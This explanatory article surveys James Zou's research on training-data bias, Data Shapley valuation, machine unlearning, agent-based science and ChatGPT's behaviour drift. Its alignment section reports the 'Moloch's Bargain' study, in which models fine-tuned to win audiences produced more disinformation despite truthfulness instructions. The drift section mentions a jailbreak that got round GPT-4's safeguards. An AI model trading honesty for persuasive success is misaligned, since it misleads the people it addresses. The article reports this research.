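# James Zou on the value of training data, changing language models and trustworthy AI

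## Who James Zou is and what he means by trustworthy AI

James Zou is an associate professor of biomedical data science at Stanford University, with courtesy appointments in computer science and electrical engineering. He builds artificial intelligence (AI) for medicine and the natural sciences and studies how these systems fail. He and Amirata Ghorbani introduced Data Shapley, which estimates what each example in a dataset contributes to a model. He also worked with Lingjiao Chen and Matei Zaharia to measure how ChatGPT's answers changed between two releases. With other co-authors, he has examined medical AI devices and AI systems that analyse data.

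Zou came to biology from mathematics. He studied mathematics and physics at Duke, spent another year studying mathematics at Cambridge and, according to his CV, finished a Harvard doctorate in applied mathematics in December 2013. He told the science journalist Vivien Marx, in *AI agents and human scientists*, that he knew little biology when he began the doctorate. He was drawn to it by the discovery that a few molecular factors can turn a mature cell back into a stem cell. According to a 2026 conference biography, AI Engineer's *James Zou*, he joined Stanford in 2016 after a fellowship at Berkeley and a period at Microsoft Research, and he now leads Stanford's AI for Science Lab. The biography lists Together AI as his affiliation for the conference. In a job advertisement, *Frontier Agents Intern (Fall 2026)*, Together AI describes its business as cloud services on which customers train,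 fine-tune and deploy models. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the AI agents that Zou is most enthusiastic about.

### The basic terms, on one example

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within thirty days of going home. It has 12,000 old records, each listing a patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results and whether the patient returned. A program that sorts patients into "likely to return" and "unlikely to return" is called a classifier. To build one, engineers use 10,000 of the records as training data. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The other 2,000 records are the test set. The classifier isn't trained on them, so the share it gets right estimates how accurate it will be on new patients.

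That estimate holds only for new patients who resemble the old ones. Suppose 90% of the records come from one group of patients and 10% from another, and the model is right about 95% of the first group but only 60% of the second. A test set drawn at random from these records has the same mix, so the hospital measures an accuracy of 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%, which is 91.5%. If a second hospital buys the same model and half of its patients belong to the second group, accuracy there is only 77.5%. Much of what Zou has said about trust over eight years concerns this problem.

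A large language model (LLM) learns from text. It computes how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far, and writes an answer by repeating that step. The request it answers is called the prompt. For example, a doctor might paste in a discharge letter and ask whether the patient is likely to return to hospital. If the answers are poor, the hospital can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for instance on old letters paired with whether each patient returned. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and carries out a task over many steps. To answer a question about readmissions in general, an agent could query the records database, write code that fits a classifier, run it, read the error message and try again.

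### Data before algorithms

In July 2018 Zou and the historian of science Londa Schiebinger published a comment in *Nature*, *Design AI so that it's fair*, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) listed as *AI can be sexist and racist*. Zou and Schiebinger (2018) complained that computer scientists win credit for more sophisticated algorithms while paying little attention to how data is collected and labelled. Their main example was ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that researchers use to train image classifiers. More than 45% of the pictures came from the United States, home to 4% of the world's people, while only 3% came from China and India, home to 36%. Classifiers labelled a photograph of an American bride in white "bride" and "wedding", but labelled one of a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume".

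Zou and Schiebinger pointed out that a learning algorithm usually maximises overall accuracy, so it favours the largest group, which supplies most of the data. The test set is usually a random slice of the same collection, with the same gaps, so testing does not expose the problem. Their medical example was a 2017 skin-cancer classifier. Its developers had trained it on 129,450 images, fewer than 5% of them showing dark-skinned people, and had not tested it on dark-skinned patients. Zou and Schiebinger said its performance could vary, but did not show that it was worse on dark skin. A later study by Roxana Daneshjou, Zou and colleagues found that leading dermatology models did perform worse on dark skin.

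They proposed that every training set come with a standard description of who is in it and how its makers gathered and labelled it, and that machine-learning conferences require this description for submission. They also suggested technical remedies, such as constraining a model to perform comparably across groups, or reducing its dependence on attributes such as ethnicity and on whatever correlates with them. Another proposal was an "AI audit", in which one algorithm tests another for bias. Zou had already helped to build one for word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in space so that words with related meanings lie close together. The audit used the embedding to complete analogies, and the results included "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse".

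The authors conceded that a designer can equalise accuracy between groups only if the records state who belongs to which group, and must decide beforehand which biases matter. They also left open whether data should represent the world as it is or a world that many would prefer. The readmission model shows why that question is awkward. If poorer patients stay away because they cannot pay, the model will learn from the records that those patients were well. Adding more poor patients to the training data would only reinforce the error.

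In January 2022, Zou said in the Stanford HAI article *Data-Centric AI* that researchers have to ask whether their data measure what they are studying, or at least a legitimate stand-in for it. He called better data for training and evaluation "one of the best ways to improve algorithms' trustworthiness", and predicted that data work would eventually take up most of AI researchers' time. He complained that making a good dataset was still a craft. To make it more like engineering, he, Ce Zhang of ETH Zurich and their colleagues released DCBench, a set of puzzles with known solutions. In one type of puzzle, the solver has to find the smallest dataset that will still train a given model; in another, the solver has to clean a dataset efficiently.

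### Why the clinician keeps the last word

Two months later Zou gave a podcast interview on trust in health care. According to the accompanying summary, Stanford HAI's *Trust is AI's Most Critical Contribution to Health Care* (2022), he thinks medical AI is useful only if patients and doctors have faith in it. He counted his efforts to expose and overcome bias among his most important contributions. But patients can trust an unreliable model. Zou's later statements are more useful because they tie trust to something a hospital can check.

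The clearest of them is a March 2026 interview in the *European Medical Journal*, EMJ's *James Zou* (2026). Zou said that clinicians must still make the most important decisions, such as the final diagnosis or the choice of treatment, though they need not review every step. The interviewer asked why clinicians should revise AI's decisions when some studies suggest that it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Zou did not dispute the studies. He answered that an algorithm may be very reliable in the hospitals whose data trained it, but nobody can be sure how it will behave in a new clinic with different patients.

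This argument rests on uncertainty and doesn't claim that doctors have better judgement than machines. It weakens as the uncertainty shrinks, which is presumably why Zou added "at least for now". A hospital has less reason to overrule a model it has tested thoroughly on its own patients than one it knows only from the vendor's marketing. For the same reason, Zou advises vendors to state which populations they trained on, and clinics whose patients differ to run their own tests. Buyers should not assume that a headline accuracy figure applies elsewhere, since excellent results at Stanford may not carry over to a rural clinic.

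He gave a second reason in an undated McKinsey podcast interview, *James Zou on integrating AI agents into biology R&D and drug discovery*. He said that an algorithm looking at a difficult image by itself can miss the wider picture of the patient, which the human expert supplies. This reason weakens as the model gets more of the information the doctor has, and a model that reads the whole record has much of it. Both reasons also assume that the clinician will notice when the model is wrong, but Zou acknowledged in the *EMJ* interview that clinicians are still learning how to evaluate these tools.

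### From tool to co-scientist

Since 2025 Zou has talked less about classifiers and more about agents. In a February 2025 *Lancet* essay, quoted on the *Research News* page of Stanford's Department of Biomedical Data Science, he urged clinicians to stop treating AI as a set of "sophisticated calculators" and to accept it as a teammate. He told Marx that a person who uses AI as a tool brings the question and the data and interprets the output. An AI co-scientist may propose the research idea, design the experiment, analyse the data and sometimes write the paper, while humans keep what he called "the final quality control".

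His main example is the Virtual Lab, a system Kyle Swanson built under the supervision of Zou and John Pak. Its agents hold meetings in which one plays the professor and others play specialists such as an immunologist or a data scientist. Scientists asked them to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. The team produced 92 candidates, and laboratory experiments identified some that worked, including two that bound newer variants better. Zou told McKinsey that the agents' share of the work cost a few hundred dollars and that the laboratory testing was the expensive part.

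The Virtual Lab has its own checks. A critic agent attends every meeting and looks for flaws in the others' arguments. The agents discuss each question about five times in parallel, and the professor agent looks for the consensus. They work inside a closed software environment and talk in ordinary language so people can read the transcripts. Zou acknowledged that agents might communicate more efficiently in an internal code, but he thought this wouldn't justify the loss of transparency.

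People cannot yet rely very far on agents to correct one another, judging by what Zou reported in February 2026 on *Approaching the AI Event Horizon*, a live podcast from The Cognitive Revolution. He and his colleagues gave teams of agents the exercises that business schools use on human teams, in which each member holds part of a puzzle. The teams did little better than their best single member. Better-informed agents tended to defer to less-informed ones, and rewriting the prompts barely helped. Zou also told Marx that language models tend not to acknowledge gaps in their knowledge.

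An outside check is therefore worth more, and how easy it is to get depends on the field. Zou and his co-workers have trained models to search for new solutions to mathematical problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify, because a computer can score a proposed answer at once. Even there, he said, an early experiment produced fast code that worked well only for matrices of one shape. Like the readmission model, the code scored well on the cases tested and worse elsewhere. In biology the check is usually an experiment, which is slow and expensive.

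In July 2026 Zou told Armitage (2026), in *Agentic AI in biomedical research*, that his group used agents "in almost every stage of our research", from refining project ideas to reviewing manuscripts before submission. On some projects the lead researcher is an agent. As before, he said that agents still make mistakes, that experts must assess what they produce, and that researchers must validate the findings in a real laboratory. The main change since 2018 is that he is willing to hand over more work to AI, but he still requires an independent test at the end.

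### Alignment and regulation

Zou has one paper that bears directly on alignment, the problem of keeping a model's behaviour in line with what people intend. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A third model played twenty audience members with different personas, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then fine-tuned the two small models on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. Another model checked the results for falsehoods and other harms.

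The trained models usually won more often, but harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The two exceptions were both in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell.

The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but in the paper's tables these figures come from different models trained by different methods. The first is Llama's and the second is Qwen's, whose own vote share rose by 2.4 points. The abstract's sales figures also combine results from the two training methods. The general pattern still holds, but the paired figures don't show how much honesty was lost for a given gain in success, as they seem to. People chose the trained model's sales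 pitches over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, which confirms one part of the result.

El and Zou concluded that preventing a race to the bottom will take stronger governance and incentives that make companies bear the social costs of what they deploy. Zou's other work on regulation has stayed close to his own field. His Stanford HAI profile, *James Zou*, lists a June 2022 brief, with Eric Wu as first author, in favor of stronger approval standards for AI medical devices at the US Food and Drug Administration. In November 2022 he joined Jennifer King and others in a response to the Federal Trade Commission on commercial surveillance and data security. In these papers and interviews, Zou is concerned with reliability and does not set out a view on catastrophic risk from AI.

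## Putting a value on training data, and deleting it

If a model is only as reliable as its data, its developer needs to know which training examples help it and which harm it. One test is to remove an example, retrain the model and measure the drop in performance. This drop is the example's leave-one-out value. The test fails when examples resemble one another. If a dataset holds two copies of a patient's record, each copy has a value of zero, because the model can learn the same information from the other copy.

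Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed the Data Shapley value. It adapts a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a reward among players who earned it together. In Data Shapley, the players are training examples, or groups of them such as all the records from one hospital, and the reward is the trained model's performance.

### How Data Shapley works

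The calculation needs a fixed set of training data, a learning algorithm and a performance score, V. For any subset S of the training data, V(S) is the score of a model trained on S alone, such as its percentage accuracy on a test set. An example's value is defined only relative to these three things, so changing any of them can change the value.

Ghorbani and Zou set three conditions for a fair value. An example that never changes the score, whatever data it joins, gets zero. Two examples that always change the score by the same amount get the same value. If the score is a sum of separate scores, such as one for each patient in the test set, an example's value is the sum of its values for each. The Data Shapley value of example i is

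φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where n is the number of training examples and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets that are the same size as S. The formula averages what i adds to subsets of each size, then averages over the sizes. Lining the examples up in every possible order, and averaging what i adds when its turn comes, gives the same answer.

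Leave-one-out also meets Ghorbani and Zou's three conditions, so their claim that any value meeting them must have this form, up to a constant, isn't quite right. Shapley's theorem has a fourth condition, that the values add up to the whole gain from the data. This condition rules out leave-one-out and fixes the constant at 1/n.

Suppose records A and B are copies and C is different. With no data the model scores 50. It scores 70 with A, with B or with both, and 50 with C alone. It scores 80 with A and C, with B and C, or with all three. There are six possible orders:

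| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| **Average** | **11.67** | **11.67** | **6.67** |

The averages add up to 30, the full rise from 50 to 80. The leave-one-out values are 0, 0 and 10, so A and B look worthless, even though removing both lowers the score to 50.

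With 1,000 examples there are 2^1000 subsets, a number with 302 digits, and each would need its own trained model. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values with an algorithm they call Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley:

1. Put the training examples in a random order and record the score with no data.
2. Add the first example, train the model and record the change in the score. That change is one estimate of the example's value.
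3. Add the next example, train again and record the change, and so on down the line.
4. Stop once the score is so close to the full dataset's score that the difference could be noise in the test set. Count every remaining example as adding zero.
5. Repeat with new random orders, averaging each example's estimates, until the averages settle.

Step 4 saves most of the computation, since one more example rarely makes a difference when a model already has plenty. On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 examples, small enough to compute the true values exactly, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with those values.

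### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Ghorbani and Zou took 3,000 training messages for a spam filter and flipped the labels on 600 of them. They inspected the messages from the lowest value upwards, as someone cleaning the data might, and found the mislabelled ones early. When they used leave-one-out values instead, the search did about as well as inspecting messages at random.

Another experiment used UK Biobank, a collection of health data from half a million volunteers. Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 health centres by how much their records helped a model predict colon cancer. Nottingham's value was clearly negative, which means adding its records tended to make the model worse. They hypothesized that Nottingham's patients were unusual. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole dataset, but in Nottingham the diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly in age.

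This explanation is uncertain. The colon cancer training set had only 3,180 patients, about 145 per centre, and a sample that small can hide a real difference. The values also depended on the kind of model. When Ghorbani and Zou used three kinds of model to rank the centres for colon cancer, the correlations between the rankings were only 0.33 to 0.49.

For the third experiment they trained a gender classifier on face photographs in which 21% of the people were women and 5% were Black. They used a second collection, balanced by sex and skin colour, to compute each photograph's value. Then they removed the photographs with negative values, gave the most valuable ones more weight and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on 400 other faces from the balanced collection rose from 84.1% to 91.5%. All the photographs with negative values showed men, and the most valuable fifth showed women.

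Ghorbani and Zou did not propose paying people exactly their Shapley value, although the paper opens with the question of how to compensate people for their data. They noted that the Shapley value ignores privacy and people's personal connection to their data, and thought it more useful for the insight it gives. The three records show another difficulty with payment. If B's owner withdrew, A's value would rise from 11.67 to 25, even though A had not changed.

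### Where the values mislead

Suppose a developer can afford only two of the three records. A and B have the highest Shapley values, but a model trained on them would score 70, while one trained on A and C would score 80. A and B are copies, and each has a high value because of what it adds when the other is absent. A developer who buys both doesn't get that benefit twice.

This problem is general. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which Zou co-authored, proves that, without some restriction on V, no rule that uses only Shapley values can be guaranteed to do better than chance at telling which of two datasets is more useful. A dataset of n examples has 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets, each with its own score, and the Shapley calculation reduces all those scores to n numbers.

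In their example, three clients supply data to a model whose test set covers three equally common kinds of case. In the first situation, each client has data on a different kind. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both have data on the same two kinds, and client 3 has data on the remaining one. Each client has a value of one third in both situations, but clients 1 and 3 together cover two thirds of the cases in the first and all of them in the second.

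The theorem covers every conceivable V, including many that would never arise in practice. Wang and colleagues also proved that Data Shapley selects the best subset when three conditions hold: the data are a mixture of good and bad examples, replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the score, and the developer wants exactly as many examples as there are good ones. This result fits the spam experiment. When they flipped many labels in their own datasets, Data Shapley's selections came close to or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. On clean data, its selections were either slightly better than an average random subset or worse. Data Shapley is therefore better at finding bad data than at choosing among good data.

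Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, tested how choices a developer makes before valuation affect the results. They deleted entries from nine datasets and handled the gaps in 12 ways, such as filling them with the column's average. The method changed the examples' values and ranks, even for examples that had no gaps. In one case the correlation between two rankings was only 0.32, though one of the two methods discarded every column with a gap, so the models were trained on different information.

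Their results on rare groups are more worrying. In a dataset of climate simulations, 91.3% had run successfully, and the failed ones tended to get lower Shapley values. Removing the lowest-valued 20% of examples worsened the balance between classes in most of the nine datasets. Ghorbani and Zou had also found lower values for racial minorities in hospital readmission data. When the score measures overall accuracy, data about the largest group gets higher values, the problem Zou and Schiebinger had described in 2018. In the face experiment, where the scoring set was balanced, the women's photographs got the highest values. Naggita and LaChance argue against using these values to set prices, and want anyone who publishes them to attach a card with details of how they were computed.

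### Steadier and cheaper values

Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, tried to make an example's value depend less on the data that happen to surround it. Their distributional Shapley value is the example's average Data Shapley value over random datasets of a chosen size, m, drawn from the same population. They proved that it equals

ν(z) = E[V(S ∪ {z}) − V(S)]

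where E means an average over random draws of S. To estimate it, pick a number k between 1 and m at random, draw k − 1 examples from the population, and train one model with z and one without. Record the difference in score, and average over many draws.

They also proved that similar examples get similar values if the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that swapping one example for a similar one barely changes the score. They could therefore compute values for a sample of examples and predict the rest. This, together with a sampling scheme that favours small datasets, made the calculation 500 times faster on 50,000 images.

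In a simulated market, a broker set prices without seeing the buyers' own data. The broker's ranking of the examples generally agreed well with the values the buyers later computed. Where the correlation was lower, at about 0.6, the broker and buyers still agreed on the purchase's total value. This pricing method works only if the buyer's data come from a population similar to the broker's.

Distributional values still require many trained models, which is out of the question for an LLM. Jiachen Wang, who also led the critique of data selection, found a way to do it with one. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, use the fact that a neural network learns in many small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. For any example, one can compute a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a change in each of the network's parameters would affect its error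 on that example. In the simplest version of the method, a training example's credit for one step is

learning rate × (gradient on the training example · gradient on a validation example)

where the learning rate sets the size of the step, the dot is a dot product and the validation example is one kept aside for scoring. The credit is positive if learning from the training example also reduces the error on the validation example. Adding up the credit over all steps gives the example's value, at almost no extra cost in time. A more exact version roughly doubles the training time and divides credit among near-copies.

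Wang and his co-authors tried this on GPT-2, a small, early language model, with text from a public collection called the Pile. About 16% of the texts had negative values. When they removed these texts and trained again, the model reached the same test performance in about 25% fewer steps. The first run takes more computation than the second one saves, so the cleaning saves computation overall only if developers reuse the data.

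The method also detected influence that word-matching misses. When the team had GPT-4 write new text on the same topic as a training article, the article ranked about 142nd in value among some 320,000 texts, but about 20,900th by word overlap. Wang and colleagues conclude that some copyright owners deserve a share of the revenue even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. In practice, however, developers need the validation data before training starts, and the fast calculation does not carry over directly to Adam, a popular training algorithm.

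Developers of large models more often compare whole datasets than single examples. They train a small model on each candidate dataset, then train the large model on the one that gives the best result. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Zou co-authored, tests this practice. Slightly raising the learning rate in the small runs reversed which of two versions of a web-text collection looked better. The large model's settings are tuned to the chosen dataset, so developers may pick the wrong one from the small runs.

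Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The effect of a dataset then depends almost entirely on the dot product in the formula above, which ranks datasets much the same way in small and large models. Across 23 datasets, the correlation between the small models' rankings and those of a larger, fully tuned model rose from below 0.75 at the small models' usual learning rates to above 0.92 at very low ones. Developers can therefore use small runs with very low learning rates to guide their choice of data, although the largest model in the experiments had only one billion parameters.

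### Deleting a patient from a model

The owner of a record may want it deleted, whatever its value. In the three-record example, deleting B does not reduce accuracy, but a model trained on B may still carry traces of it. One of the researchers behind *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) had received an email from UK Biobank saying that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. Researchers can easily erase the rows from their files, but by then they had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. Retraining every model after every withdrawal would certainly remove the data, but it would take a great deal of computation.

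Zou was the senior author, and the team began by defining what a cheaper method must achieve. Let A(D) be the model that learning algorithm A produces from dataset D, and let D₋ᵢ be the dataset without example i. An operation R deletes example i if

R(D, A(D), i) =ᵈ A(D₋ᵢ)

where =ᵈ means "has the same probability distribution as". Training usually involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. The definition requires every possible model to be as likely after deletion as after retraining without the example. It does not guarantee privacy for anyone who remains. A program that published its entire dataset would satisfy it, provided the new edition left out the deleted person.

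Ginart and colleagues met this standard for k-means, a method that sorts data into k clusters. Ordinary k-means picks k starting centres, assigns each data point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Deleting any point shifts an average slightly, which may change everything that follows. The team's quantized k-means prevents most of these changes by rounding:

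1. Choose the starting centres from among the data points and save them.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre and compute the average of each cluster.
3. Round each average to the nearest point on a grid whose position is random. Save the average, the rounded centre and the size of the cluster.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, stopping early if the clusters get worse.
5. When someone asks for a deletion, use the saved figures to check whether any rounded centre would have been different without that person's point. If none would, update the saved figures and keep the centres. If one would, or if the point was a starting centre, retrain from scratch.

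Suppose a cluster of 1,000 points has an average of 4.320 and the grid points are 0.1 apart, at 4.3, 4.4 and so on. The centre rounds to 4.3. Deleting a point at 9 lowers the average to 4.315, which still rounds to 4.3, so the model doesn't change. If the average had been 4.351, the same deletion would have lowered it to 4.346 and moved the rounded centre from 4.4 to 4.3, and the algorithm would have had to retrain.

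The team also built a divide-and-conquer version, which randomly splits the data into small groups, clusters each group, then clusters the resulting centres. Deleting a data point requires redoing the clustering only for its group and for the centres.

They tested both versions on six datasets with 1,000 deletions each. Counting the initial training, quantized k-means was between 2.2 and 584 times as fast as retraining each time. It did best on a million records of network traffic and worst on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 measurements each. The divide-and-conquer version was 13 to 71 times as fast. The paper reports an average speed-up of more than 100 times across the two versions, but the average was about 226 for quantized k-means and 30 for divide-and-conquer. The rounding made the clusters slightly worse, raising the error that k-means is designed to minimise by 1% to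 16%.

Clustering is much simpler than the disease classifiers that the UK Biobank email affected. The team suggested that rounding might also work for neural networks but left the question open, and thought that large networks might need approximate deletion.

### Unlearning in large language models

Seven years later, exact deletion is still impractical for LLMs. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining the "gold standard" but says it is too expensive for modern models, so most researchers work on approximations. A common one is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse by adjusting the model to increase its errors on the unwanted examples.

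*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves that this cannot always work. When two simple regression models are trained on the same data in two stages, but in opposite orders, gradient ascent makes their behaviour diverge exponentially fast, so after enough steps they cannot both match the model that retraining would produce. The proof does not cover LLMs, but developers do train them in stages. Quantized k-means avoids this problem because it saves a record of its training, whereas gradient ascent works only from the finished model.

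In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that much of what researchers call unlearning in LLMs isn't unlearning. They want to reserve the word for the standard set by Ginart and colleagues and others, that the model be exactly or approximately equivalent to one retrained without the data. Many studies test only whether the model stops giving the unwanted answer. A model can pass that test by refusing to reply, whereas one that had never seen the data might still get some answers partly right. Rephrasing the question, translating it or fine-tuning the model a little further is often enough to bring the "forgotten" material back.

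They also point out that a model can learn skills from data as well as facts. If a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions without permission, blocking the questions in that collection does not remove the general mathematical skill the model gained. Measuring how much of that skill came from the collection requires a comparison with a model trained without it. Yoon and colleagues note that TOFU, a test built on fictitious authors, includes such a comparison, but that several later studies using TOFU left it out.

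Results also depend on how researchers combine the measurements. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to late August 2026, describes a comparison of methods on TOFU. One method, GradDiff, suppressed the target text strongly but did badly on privacy because its behaviour differed from the retrained model's. Leaving privacy out of the overall score reversed the ranking in GradDiff's favour.

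Removing a patient's details from an AI agent's model may not remove them from the agent, which may also hold them in its saved memories, its search index or summaries of earlier conversations. The agent can still retrieve these copies after the details have been removed from the model. Xu and colleagues concluded that tests of the model alone cannot establish that the information is gone from the whole system, or that it will not return after the next update.

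## How language models change, and how to steer them

Companies that offer language models as a service keep revising them, often by further fine-tuning, and may not change the service's name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured how much the answers changed for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models that ran ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered developers a March 2023 version and a June 2023 version of each model, and the team sent both versions the same prompts on eight tasks. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0.1 so that repeated runs would differ little.

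| Task for GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered (50 problems) | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Answering opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answering questions that need several facts ("multi-hop") | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. Its accuracy on primes rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, while its multi-hop score fell by almost 9 points.

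Chance explains little of this change. When the team gave each version of GPT-3.5 the opinion survey twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed. Answers can also change much more than average scores do. On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, while 27.9% of its answers changed.

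### What was different in June

Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. Their prime-number prompt asked the model to think step by step, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 did so in March, when its answers averaged 638 characters, but by June they averaged four, the length of "[No]". Asking for steps raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June.

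A second mathematical task gave the same pattern. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10, and 1² + 0² = 1. When the team asked GPT-4 to count the happy numbers in a short interval and to show its steps, accuracy fell from 83.6% for the March version to 35.2% for the June version. Without the request for steps, the June version did slightly better, 32.0% against 27.0%. Nearly all of the decline therefore came from the June version no longer showing its working.

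The team also directly tested how well GPT-4 followed instructions. When asked to answer yes or no in square brackets, it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. These figures exaggerate the change, since the June version did use the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer. Another test gives more convincing evidence of a decline: when told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in response to sensitive questions, GPT-4 followed the instruction 74% of the time in March and 19% in June.

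The multi-hop result fits less well with the hypothesis that GPT-4 got worse at following instructions. For that task, GPT-4 worked inside a program that searched Wikipedia and could only read replies in a set format. In an example from March, GPT-4 found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, and the program returned an error. If that was common, the June version scored higher because it followed the formatting instruction better. The hypothesis describes many of the changes but not all of them, and it doesn't explain what OpenAI did to cause them.

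Some of the changes may have been deliberate. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. When the team added a popular "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, it answered 78% of the same questions in March and 31% in June. Its refusals also became shorter and gave fewer reasons.

### Capability and behaviour

The first version of the paper, in July 2023, covered fewer tasks and had a more alarming headline result, that GPT-4's accuracy on primes had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, which some users already suspected. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disagreed. They distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do when prompted well, from its behaviour on a given prompt. They argued that a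 model acquires its capabilities mainly in its long and expensive first round of training, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can bring a capability out or suppress it. Regular updates should therefore change behaviour a great deal but capability very little.

One of their two specific complaints was that the code test failed any answer that contained anything besides code. The June version had started to put its code between marks that make it display neatly on a web page but stop it from running. When the extra text was later removed and the code tested again, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so its code had improved even though its original score fell sharply. Chen and colleagues still counted the marks as a fault, because the prompt had asked for code only and a company that fed the answers straight into other software would have seen that software fail.

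The other complaint was that all 500 numbers in the first test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view all four models were "equally awful". They also noticed that the March version sometimes only appeared to reason. When asked about 19,997, it listed every prime it needed to test and then, without testing them, answered that none divided the number.

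Chen and colleagues revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, which is where the 84.0% and 51.1% come from. Combining these figures with the first version's results on primes gives the number of correct answers of each kind:

| GPT-4's correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 488 of 500 | 12 of 500 |
| Composites | 352 of 500 | 499 of 500 |

The critics were right about the June version of GPT-4, which labeled 987 of the 1,000 numbers composite, so its answers gave almost no information about which were prime. They were wrong about the March version, at least on these numbers. It labeled 352 of the composites correctly, while a model that answered "prime" 97.6% of the time regardless of the number would have got about 12 right.

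The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two sides used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor chose products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of those have a factor below 30, and about 67% end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those 67% composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test, almost exactly GPT-4's March score. The same model would answer "prime" every time on Narayanan and Kapoor's numbers.

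This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, but some of the March answers support it. GPT-4 correctly rejected 16,450 and 9,175, which are divisible by 2 and 5 respectively, but wrongly said that 3 does not divide 4,323. Chen and colleagues published all the answers, so anyone can check the rest.

The happy number results are harder for the critics to explain. In June GPT-4 nearly always answered 0 or 1, which was enough to score 35.2%. Its March score of 83.6% is too high for such a habit, so it was probably doing much of the calculation then. That still doesn't show that the June version had lost the ability. Someone would have to try many ways of asking for the steps and fail with all of them, and the study compared only a prompt that asked for steps with one that did not. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor attributed the change to prompts, saying that slightly different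 ones were now needed to bring out the same capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the distinction is little comfort to someone whose software has stopped working. Finding prompts that work reliably takes effort, and an update can undo that work. OpenAI's dated versions helped, but the company kept each one for only a few months.

### Drift since 2023

Other researchers found drift in the same period. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over several months and found that its scores changed in steps, between March and April and again between June and July, as one would expect if OpenAI had released new versions then. Its score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 58.07% to 48.20% in the first step. Its score on an emotion-recognition test rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then fell back to 25.10% by September.

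The problem has continued with newer models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also criticises earlier drift studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, because none of them states how small a change it could detect.

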